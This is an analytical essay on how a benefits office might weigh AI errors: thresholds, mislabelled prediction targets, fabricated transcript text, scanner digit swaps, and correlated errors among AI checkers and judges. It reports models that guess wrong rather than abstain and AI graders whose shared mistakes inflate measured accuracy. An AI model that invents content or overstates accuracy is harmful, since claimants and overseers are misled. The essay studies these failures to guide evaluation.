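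A system can also give good probabilities in one place and bad ones in another, because the share of ineligible claims is different. Elkan derives a correction for this, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of ineligibility divided by the probability of eligibility:

New odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

The system's scores need correcting when the share of ineligible claims in its training data differs from the share in the office. Suppose half the claims in the training data were ineligible, but only 20% of the office's claims are. The correction divides the odds that a claim is ineligible by four, so a claim that the system scores at 0.86 has only a 60% probability of being ineligible, and the office should pay it. To deny only claims whose true probability of being ineligible is above 0.86, the office would have to set the threshold at 0.96. The correction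 assumes that eligible claims look the same in the training data as in the office, and that ineligible claims do too.

Large language models raise a further problem, because they often return a decision without a probability. A buyer could try to solve this by stating in the prompt how much worse one error is than the other. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on four older models that anyone can download, from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Each model judged from descriptions of 768 patients whether their risk of diabetes was high or low. The stated ratios ranged from 20 to 1 in one direction to 20 to 1 in the other, and the prompts used three wordings.

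A model that used this information would call more patients high-risk as missed cases became more serious, and fewer as false alarms became more serious. This happened in only two of the twelve combinations of model and wording, both with the larger models and the original wording. The same models failed when the researchers paraphrased the sentence. One of them became less likely to call patients high-risk when told that missed diagnoses were more serious. Without this information in the prompt, all four models tended to call patients high-risk, but to different degrees. The smallest did so for 72% of the patients who did not develop diabetes. A buyer who never specifies how serious each error is therefore gets a trade-off between them that the buyer didn't choose.

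These models had to answer without reasoning first. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six newer small models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, then presented the same evidence with a cost for each kind of error and asked for a decision. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Step-by-step reasoning cut this to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, and further training reduced it again, though less reliably when the problem took an unfamiliar form.

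Two other results matter to a buyer. Mentioning the costs changed the models' stated probabilities, even though the evidence was the same. When Yamin and colleagues left out a cost that the decision depended on, models that answered directly were right about what information they had in at most 43% of cases. Training raised that to at least 93% for five of the six models.

The same paper describes the leading models as imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers, so these failures may be mostly limited to small models. Many offices will use small models anyway, to save money or to keep claimants' data on their own computers. An office can avoid much of the difficulty by asking the model only for a probability, without mentioning costs, and applying the threshold in ordinary software. The office would still have to check those probabilities against investigated claims, because a model can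 act consistently on a probability that is wrong.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Changing the decision threshold cannot fix a system that predicts the wrong quantity. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied it at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

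The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score for the next year. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' health and later medical costs.

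The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 in the following year and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

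Both results can hold because the developers trained the algorithm to predict spending, and hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of spending therefore understated Black patients' needs. The study attributes the spending gap to unequal access to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients.

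Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Lowering the cut-off would have admitted more patients of both groups, but would still have ranked healthier white patients above sicker Black patients.

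They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
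| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A buyer who judged the models by how well they found expensive patients would choose the first, while one who wanted to find the sickest would choose the last. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores under the original model. Changing only the prediction target reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

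The study did not measure how well doctors would have chosen patients without the algorithm, so it can't show whether the algorithm was better or worse than the people it assisted. It does show that doctors who saw the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

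### Who bears the errors

The difficulty in the Obermeyer study also arises with the benefits office's average cost of $3,000 per wrongful denial. Suppose a wrongful denial costs $1,000 for a claimant with savings and $5,000 for one without, and workers make the mistake equally often with both, which gives the $3,000 average. If an AI makes the same 1,000 wrongful denials and 4,000 wrongful payments as the workers, but all its wrongful denials fall on claimants without savings, its errors cost $7.0 million a year instead of $5.0 million.

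Such a pattern could arise unintentionally. Poorer claimants may have more employers, more changes of address and worse scans, which could lead to more errors on their claims, just as speech-recognition systems make more errors with some speakers than with others. The office has to count errors separately for each group to detect the pattern, and small groups need larger samples.

The safety of a chatbot's advice can depend on who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) put questions about health and money to three leading models of the time. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without a profile of the person asking. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable people, such as those with little money, poor health and no support, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The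 study did not check the judge against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

The cost matrix can in principle account for such differences, as it does for large and small card transactions. With the figures above, the office should deny a claimant without savings only when the probability of ineligibility exceeds 0.91, and a claimant with savings only when it exceeds 0.67. Many people would object that a public office should hold everyone to the same standard of evidence, and the law may require this. An office that agrees can keep a single threshold and reduce the unequal harm in other ways, such as phoning claimants without savings before denying them.

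### Who sets the costs

These results depend on the $3,000 and $500 figures, and people with different interests would choose different ones. If the office considers only its own budget, a wrongful denial costs it nothing unless the claimant appeals. On that view, the workers' errors cost $2.0 million, the AI's cost $0.5 million, and the AI is the better choice. The federal penalties for high SNAP payment error rates also push states toward this view. Claimants might say $3,000 is far too low for an eviction.

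The same disagreement arises outside public benefits. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the balance between treating a healthy patient and missing a sick one as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a method for scoring bias in language models, counts bias in severe uses such as medicine and recruitment three times as heavily as bias in mild ones such as news summaries. The paper acknowledges that the categories involve subjective judgement. Severity ratings such as GDPval's don't specify how much worse one level is than another, so anyone who wants to weigh errors of different severity against each other has to choose the weights.

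Choosing a threshold means deciding how much worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful payment. A threshold of 0.86 treats it as about six times as bad, and 0.99 as 99 times as bad. If the vendor's engineers choose the threshold, they are making benefits policy. It would be better for officials who answer to the public to choose the ratio and publish it.

They don't need to agree on an exact figure. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls the usual comparisons "brittle", partly because costs are seldom known precisely. The remedy is to find the ratio at which the decision would change. If the AI makes more wrongful denials than the workers and fewer wrongful payments, that ratio is:

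Break-even ratio = (workers' wrongful payments − AI's) / (AI's wrongful denials − workers')

The AI does less harm if a wrongful denial costs fewer wrongful payments than this, and more harm if it costs more. For an AI whose errors are always 80% wrongful denials, the results are:

| AI's accuracy | Wrongful denials | Wrongful payments | Cost at $3,000 and $500 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
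| 95% | 4,000 | 1,000 | $12.5 million | 1 |
| 96% | 3,200 | 800 | $10.0 million | 1.5 |
| 97% | 2,400 | 600 | $7.5 million | 2.4 |
| 98% | 1,600 | 400 | $5.0 million | 6 |
| 99% | 800 | 200 | $2.5 million | None: better at any ratio |

If the AI is as accurate as human workers, the case against it requires only that a wrongful denial is worse than a wrongful payment, whether it is 2, 6 or 20 times as bad. At 99% accuracy, the AI makes fewer errors of both kinds, so this objection no longer applies. Between those two levels, the answer depends on how much worse a wrongful denial is, and the office should say so.

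The AI with the new threshold, which makes 400 wrongful denials and 6,400 wrongful payments, does less harm than the workers only if a wrongful denial is more than four times as bad as a wrongful payment. Officials should therefore keep the workers if they put the ratio at 3, but buy the AI if they put it at 6. Medical researchers routinely make the same check on prediction models with a decision curve, which plots a model's net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, for example, uses one for a model that predicts whether liver cancer will return after a transplant.

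The office must also allow for chance in the error counts. A pilot of 500 claims would contain only about five wrongful denials by workers, and could easily contain two or nine. Because those few cases account for most of the cost of the workers' errors, the office needs a larger pilot to compare costs than to compare accuracy.

Some people will reject this exercise because they think no number of small overpayments can justify refusing a family what the law entitles it to. An office that takes this view can set a limit instead of a price. For instance, it could require that any replacement make no more wrongful denials than the workers' 1,000 a year, and only then compare wrongful payments, speed and expense. The AI at its original threshold exceeds that limit by 3,000 wrongful denials a year.

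## Errors in document processing that look correct

The harm an error does depends partly on whether anyone notices it. Suppose a claimant's payslip shows a monthly income of $1,600. If the scanner smudges the 6, the worker who opens the file will look for the paper copy or call the claimant. If the scan clearly shows $1,800, the worker has no reason to do either, so the wrong figure goes into the eligibility calculation and perhaps into next year's renewal.

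In the formula for lasting harm, r_k is the share of an error's cost that somebody later repairs. It is the product of two other quantities:

r_k = d_k × s_k

Here d_k is the chance that somebody notices an error of type k in time to act, and s_k is the share of its cost that they then repair. Suppose an error costs $1,000 if nobody repairs it, and people can repair 90% of that cost if they notice the error in time. For the same error rate, the average lasting cost per error is $280 if people notice 80% of such errors and $910 if they notice 10%.

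### Clean scans with wrong numbers

The simplest real case involves no AI. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes scanning a construction plan in July 2013 and getting a copy with the wrong floor areas. The digits were sharp and neatly laid out. The error was discovered because the copy listed one room at about 22 square metres and a much larger room next door at 14. In another document, a 65 had become an 85, which stood out because the figures in such tables normally run in ascending order.

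To save space, Xerox's machines cut the image of each page into small pieces, stored a single copy of pieces that seemed identical, and reused it across the page. When the matching was too loose, an 8 could replace a 6. A lossless version of the method also stores the differences between each piece and its substitute so that software can restore the original, but Xerox's machines seem not to have stored them.

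Xerox's support staff had never heard of the problem, although a notice in the settings and two passages in the manuals mentioned it. The company first told customers that the factory settings were safe. Kriesel then reproduced the errors with those settings, and Xerox confirmed that an eight-year-old bug in hundreds of thousands of machines could change numbers in every compression mode. Xerox released patches, but it had no central list of customers, so nobody knew how many machines were still altering numbers. The patches also could not correct old scans, because those files kept no trace of the original digits.

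Kriesel gives no error rate or comparison with a clerk copying figures by hand. The rate may have been tiny, but the owners still had up to eight years of scans in which they couldn't tell the wrong digits from the right ones. In both of Kriesel's examples, something else on the page contradicted the wrong number, but a single income figure on a payslip may have nothing beside it to reveal an error.

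### Transcripts of things nobody said

Software that generates text can add whole sentences. OpenAI promoted Whisper, the speech-to-text system it released in 2022, as having near "human level robustness and accuracy", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 short recordings in April and May 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it.

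Whisper's transcripts of 1.4% of the recordings contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or included made-up names and illnesses. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The true rate of invention was probably higher than 1.4%, because the researchers looked for inventions by transcribing each recording twice and comparing the results, which misses any that came out the same both times.

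Transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group. In the recordings of speakers with aphasia, 41% of the time contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group. Invented text was more common where pauses were longer, so the people who find it hardest to speak were most at risk of being recorded as saying things they hadn't said.

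The standard accuracy measure for transcription hides this problem. It is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (substituted words + inserted words + deleted words) / words actually spoken

Two transcripts of a 1,000-word benefits interview would both have a word error rate of 0.6% if one dropped the word "the" six times and the other added the words "and I work weekends as well". Only the second transcript could make the claimant lose the benefit.

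*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared Whisper with five other commercial services, using transcripts from October 2023. The researchers found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases were in transcripts of speakers with aphasia. Yet Whisper had a lower word error rate than Amazon's, Microsoft's and AssemblyAI's services, after adjustment for differences between speakers and recordings. A buyer who chose on word error rate would therefore have preferred Whisper to three services in which the researchers found no invented text.

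Neither study measured how often human transcribers invent text, since both treated human transcripts as correct. Fortune reported that OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", but by 2024 a tool built on it had transcribed more than 7 million medical visits.

Later systems invent less text. When Koenecke and colleagues re-ran the 187 affected recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reports that a newer OpenAI model produced about 90% fewer inventions than Whisper v2 in OpenAI's own test with background noise and silence.

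But the problem persists, partly because so many people still use Whisper. One version, large-v3, gets about 4.6 million downloads a month, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). In tests, it wrote words for 62% of 42 silent clips and 97% of 600 music clips. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that three other recent systems wrote text for between 25% and 29% of recordings that contained only noise, although Koenecke and colleagues had earlier thought that only OpenAI's system had the fault. These tests use audio chosen to provoke invented text, so the rates in ordinary interviews will be much lower.

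Training a system to write nothing during silence can make it miss real speech, an error that is just as hard to see. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that its developers had trained partly on audio without speech. It wrote words for only 17% of the silent clips, but it picked up just 41% of a set of phrases that people might really say, against 70% for large-v3. A reader can't notice a sentence missing from a transcript without hearing the recording. Zolkepli avoided this trade-off by training on both silence and spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and picked up 83% of the phrases.

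Current systems also replace words with plausible wrong ones. Appen's *MedTerm-90* (2026) tested seven of them on 1,413 real dictations by doctors. The best system got 83% of the medical terms right. Appen's reviewers rated 191 of the wrong versions potentially fatal. All seven systems wrote "hypernatremia", too much sodium in the blood, for "hyponatremia", too little. Two turned Toradol, an anti-inflammatory, into tramadol, an opioid. Appen sells training data for such systems, so it gains from showing their weaknesses, but it is easy to see why a reader would miss those two errors.

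Asking another AI model to proofread a transcript may not help much. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested whether several language models, none of them among today's strongest, could detect text that Whisper had made up. It concludes that such detection is fundamentally limited when the model has no correct text to compare with the transcript. Offices that need a transcript would not have that text.

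### Notes and summaries in official files

Many organisations now use speech recognition as the first step in writing an official record. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes. The province had tested tools from 20 approved vendors on two conversations between health workers and patients. Every tool had at least one problem, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's (2026) summary of the results. More than half recorded incorrect medical information, such as the wrong drug, and 45% fabricated something.

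Those percentages are the share of tools that made at least one error, so they are not error rates. Like Pieces Technologies' figure for its hospital summaries, they also lack a human baseline. The tests covered tools in use up to summer 2025, and a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) objected that newer generations are better. The way the province chose the tools is harder to excuse. The accuracy of the notes made up 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario could count for up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*.

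A doctor who reads the draft straight after the appointment has a good chance of spotting a wrong drug, having been in the room, but another doctor who opens the file a year later has almost none. CP24 (2026) reported the auditor's finding that users were not required to confirm that they had checked the notes. The same problem occurs in social care, where 85 local authorities now use AI transcription, according to the British charity CARE (2026). It describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute that found false warnings in some official records that a person was thinking of suicide. A colleague who reads such a warning will probably, and rightly, act on it.

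Summaries are harder still to check, because they are meant to leave things out. In 2024 the UK Home Office piloted a language model that summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages, for the officials who decide the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases in which officials had the tool with 95 in which they did not. Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, by their own records, a saving of 32%. Quality reviewers then checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share in each group. The evaluation doesn't give the size of that sample.

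Technical specialists checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before officials saw any of them. The pilot therefore did not test what officials do with a faulty summary, which matters most if the Home Office later drops the specialist check. If it keeps the check, the 23 minutes overstates the saving, because it covers only the officials' time. The saving would disappear if a specialist spent 23 minutes on each summary.

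Nobody asked people to summarise the same interviews either, so the 9% can't be compared with a human error rate. People might well do worse with a 50-page transcript. The Home Office acknowledges that the pilot was too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of claimants.

The summaries also gave no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot simple, and some officials said this reduced the time they saved. The lack of references also makes errors harder to find. An official who doubts a sentence has to search the whole transcript for its source, and when the summary omits something, there is no sentence to prompt a search. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, the tool writes new text for the decision-maker to consider and does not simply index what the claimant said. Adding page references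 would be a simple way to raise d_k.

### Different mistakes on different cases

An organisation usually designs its checks to catch the mistakes its staff make. Suppose 20,000 of the benefits office's 100,000 claims are complicated, because the claimant is self-employed or has had several jobs. The workers make 4,000 of their 5,000 errors on these claims, so a supervisor decides each complicated claim a second time. If the supervisor catches all 4,000 errors, 1,000 remain. Now suppose the AI system is wrong on 5% of both kinds of claim. It makes 1,000 errors on the complicated claims, which the supervisor catches, and 4,000 on the simple ones, which nobody checks again. The system is as accurate as the workers and goes through the same checks, but it leaves four times as many errors.

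Researchers measure how far two decision-makers go wrong on the same cases with a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two decision-makers agree on a case here if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 95% of the time, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases by chance alone. A κ of 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same cases, and a κ of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example, the workers and the AI would both be wrong on about 250 claims, and κ would be 0.

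In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) found a similar pattern with ChatGPT 3.5, a long-outdated model. They gave it 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but did worse than people on the problems that people find easy. How difficult people found a problem did not predict whether the model would solve it. Participants in the experiments still expected the model to struggle where people struggle. Managers who share that expectation will check the wrong parts of the model's work.

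Speech systems still fail on things that people find easy. In Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), speech-to-text models got 98% to 99% of dates and plain numbers right but only 57% of postal addresses. An office that tested such a system only on dates and plain numbers would see high accuracy, and might then send decision letters to the wrong addresses.

A reader's comment on alyssavance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) observes that everyday jobs have evolved around human mistakes, so putting AI into an unchanged job is bound to cause trouble. That is also a reason to change the job. If the office had both the workers and the AI decide every claim, their decisions would differ on about 9,500 claims, and only the 250 that both got wrong would go undetected. This would be a great improvement on either alone, but it would give up most of the savings from using AI.

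People also make mistakes that look correct. A clerk can type $1,800 instead of $1,600, and Appen acknowledges that human transcribers are known to confuse drugs with similar names. The studies above did not count such mistakes by workers, so they do not prove that AI makes more of them. People do have some advantages, since a typist can mark a word as inaudible and a supervisor can ask an interviewer what the claimant said. But how often this happens varies by office, and reviewers miss errors made by both people and AI. Equal error rates do not show how many errors go unnoticed, so an office has to measure that separately for its workers and for the AI.

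### Wrong answers and blanks

An AI system can avoid some errors of this kind by abstaining, which means declining to answer and passing the case on. An accuracy figure gives no credit for this, because it counts a blank and a wrong answer alike as not right. Suppose the office compares two systems that read the income figure on each of its 100,000 claims:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
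| Right | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Wrong | 5,000 | 500 |
| Left blank | 0 | 4,500 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

System A puts ten times as many wrong figures into the files as system B. Staff have to read the 4,500 documents for which system B leaves a blank, which takes 750 hours a year at ten minutes each. If they get 5% of these wrong, the files end up with 725 wrong figures, compared with 5,000 from system A. These are probably the hardest documents, but even if staff got 20% of them wrong, the total would be only 1,400.

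Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, was right on 24% and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 22%, so a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to only 26%, because it declined to answer 52%.

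Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with what it calls the hallucination rate:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

By this measure, o4-mini's rate on OpenAI's test was about 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's was 33%. If those rates applied to the 5,000 income figures that a system with 95% accuracy fails to get right, there would be about 4,930 wrong entries with o4-mini and about 1,670 with gpt-5-thinking-mini. The rates don't carry over directly, because the test covers what a model knows without a document to read. A low rate is also not enough by itself, since a system that never answered would score zero.

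Models guess partly because developers reward it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can only help. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper behind Artificial Analysis' test, therefore proposes an index that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions. An office can set its own rule in the same way. If p is the probability that the system's reading is right, the system should fill in the field only when:

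(1 − p) × cost of a wrong entry < cost of a blank

If a wrong entry costs $100 and a blank costs $5, the system should answer only when it gives its answer more than a 95% probability of being correct. Like any threshold, this catches only the errors to which the system assigns a probability below the cutoff. It would not have helped with the Xerox machines, whose software had already classed the 6 and the 8 as the same shape.

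## Errors that repeat across cases and institutions

A clerk who mistypes a figure damages one file, but the fault in Xerox's scanners was in hundreds of thousands of machines and could recur on any page that triggered it. Errors that tend to occur together are correlated, and an accuracy figure doesn't measure this correlation. It affects how much one model's mistakes vary from year to year, how many of them a second AI system catches, and what happens to a person when several institutions assess them with similar models.

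### One model and 100,000 claims

Suppose a large payroll company redesigns its payslip and prints the year's total pay where the monthly pay used to be. Some of the benefits office's 100 workers will misread it, but others will notice and tell their colleagues. A model that misreads one of these payslips will probably misread them all.

The effect on the yearly total depends on how many cases each decision-maker handles:

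Variance of yearly errors = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

In the variance formula, N is the number of decisions, p is the error rate and m is the number of decisions per decision-maker. The correlation ρ is 0 if a decision-maker's errors are independent and 1 if that decision-maker's decisions are either all right or all wrong. Each decision adds p × (1 − p) to the variance, plus ρ times that amount for each of the m − 1 other decisions by the same decision-maker. The formula assumes that different decision-makers err independently. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a total differs from its average.

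A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible. If a decision-maker gets one claim wrong, it raises the chance of an error on another from 5% to only 5.95%. But the effect grows with the number of claims:

| Who decides the 100,000 claims | Average errors | Standard deviation | Errors in a year two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, if all errors are independent | 5,000 | 69 | 5,140 |
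| 100 workers with 1,000 claims each, ρ = 0.01 | 5,000 | 230 | 5,460 |
| One model, ρ = 0.01 | 5,000 | 2,200 | 9,360 |

A correlation of 0.01 also means error rates typically differ by about 2.2 percentage points from one decision-maker to another. One worker might be wrong on 3% of claims and another on 7%, but with 100 workers these differences nearly cancel out within a year. The office has only one model, so nothing cancels out, and the model might be wrong on 3% of claims one year and 7% the next as forms, rules and claimants change. For its error rate to be as steady as the 100 workers' overall rate, the model would need a correlation about a hundredth of theirs.

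Suppose the appeals staff can correct 6,000 errors a year. The workers would almost never make more than that, but the model would in about three years out of ten, and the extra claimants would have to wait for a correction.

Correlation also makes a pilot less informative. A month's pilot tests the model only under that month's conditions. If changing conditions are what makes its errors correlate, n claims tell the office as much about the long-run error rate as this many independent ones:

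Effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With ρ at 0.01, a pilot of 500 claims gives the office only as much information about the model as roughly 83 independent claims would, and even a million claims would be equivalent to no more than 100. The same 500 claims spread over 100 workers are equivalent to about 480. The office therefore learns much more about its workers than about the model, even if both make 25 errors. Adding more claims from the same month would hardly help. The office should test the model on claims from many months, employers and types of form, which would also let it estimate ρ instead of assuming it.

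### An AI system that checks another

A second AI system seems an obvious precaution. If two systems are each wrong on 5% of claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25%, or 250 claims a year. The general formula is:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two systems' errors on the same claim. It equals the error consistency κ when the two systems have the same error rate. If ρ is 0.5, both systems are wrong on about 2.6% of claims, or about 2,600 a year. The checker is 95% accurate but catches fewer than half of the first system's errors.

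An error correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation is probably higher between two runs of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions had an average error correlation of 0.68. At that correlation, both runs would get the same 3.5% or so of the benefits office's claims wrong.

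The broadest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models. One of its datasets has 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

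Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those factors. More accurate models are still better checkers overall. Two systems that are each wrong on 2% of claims, with a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, would both be wrong on only 1.4%. But the second system would catch a smaller share of the first one's errors than it would if their errors were less correlated.

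Shared errors can also distort measured accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the ground truth for grading others, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. Suppose the grader is right on 90% of questions and the tested model on 80%, and the tested model misses every question that the grader misses. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those shared misses, the tested model scores 86%. A vendor that used an AI grader to show that its model matches human workers' accuracy could therefore unintentionally overstate the model's accuracy.

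Adding graders helps less than it seems to. The formula for the effective number of claims also applies to votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and found that their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided, so some of those "errors" are debatable. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

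In Kohli's tests, the panel did no better than its best member. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, the panel beat every individual judge, even though its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel can therefore be useful, provided nobody counts its votes as separate pieces of evidence. In one of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. The result was statistically significant if the votes counted as 1,000 independent observations, but not if each pair counted once. This happened in up to 28% of their comparisons.

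Choosing a checker that makes different mistakes is more promising, but it creates more work. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small models that anyone can download. These models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. On these figures, two leading models would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases, and a leading model paired with a small one on about 3.6%, so the much less accurate checker would let fewer errors through. But the leading model and the small one would disagree on about 35% of cases, compared with 6% for two leading models, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement.

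### Shared weaknesses or hard cases

Two systems may fail on the same claim because they share a weakness, or because the claim is hard for anyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the measured correlation between errors depends heavily on how an analyst accounts for difficulty. They reanalysed the two collections of questions from the Kim study, which Garg also co-wrote, using a new baseline that allowed some questions to be harder than others. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

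Their second experiment supports the opposite conclusion. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors looked almost independent, because the method treated any question that all of these models missed as hard. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of shared errors. They conclude that the data can't establish whether the models are independent without a judgement about what agreement to expect.

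Other researchers have measured difficulty separately. Kohli used disagreement among people. Even with ten levels of difficulty, this measure explained only 13% to 34% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues used the small models' results. Adjusting for those results left the correlation among leading models unchanged on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The leading models therefore seem to share errors on questions that are not especially hard for people or small models, although a different measure of difficulty might explain more of these errors.

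The benefits office can know its risk without knowing why the two systems make the same errors. If both are wrong on 2,600 claims, 2,600 claimants get a wrong decision whatever the reason. The remedy, however, depends on the reason. A different model might catch errors that come from shared training data, but no model can read a figure that the scanner has cut off. For those claims, the office needs a better scan or a phone call.

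### Many institutions with similar models

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term algorithmic monoculture to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They compare this to farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to algorithms that are merely similar, for example because they share training data. They point out that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on the same hiring software vendor, HireVue.

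They also propose a measure of the harm:

Outcome homogenization = share of people whom every institution fails / product of the institutions' failure rates

Suppose two benefit programmes serve the same people, and each wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the errors are independent, 0.25% of people are wrongly refused both benefits. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 2.6% are, which is 10.5 times as many. Neither programme can detect this from its own records, because its error rate is 5% in both cases.

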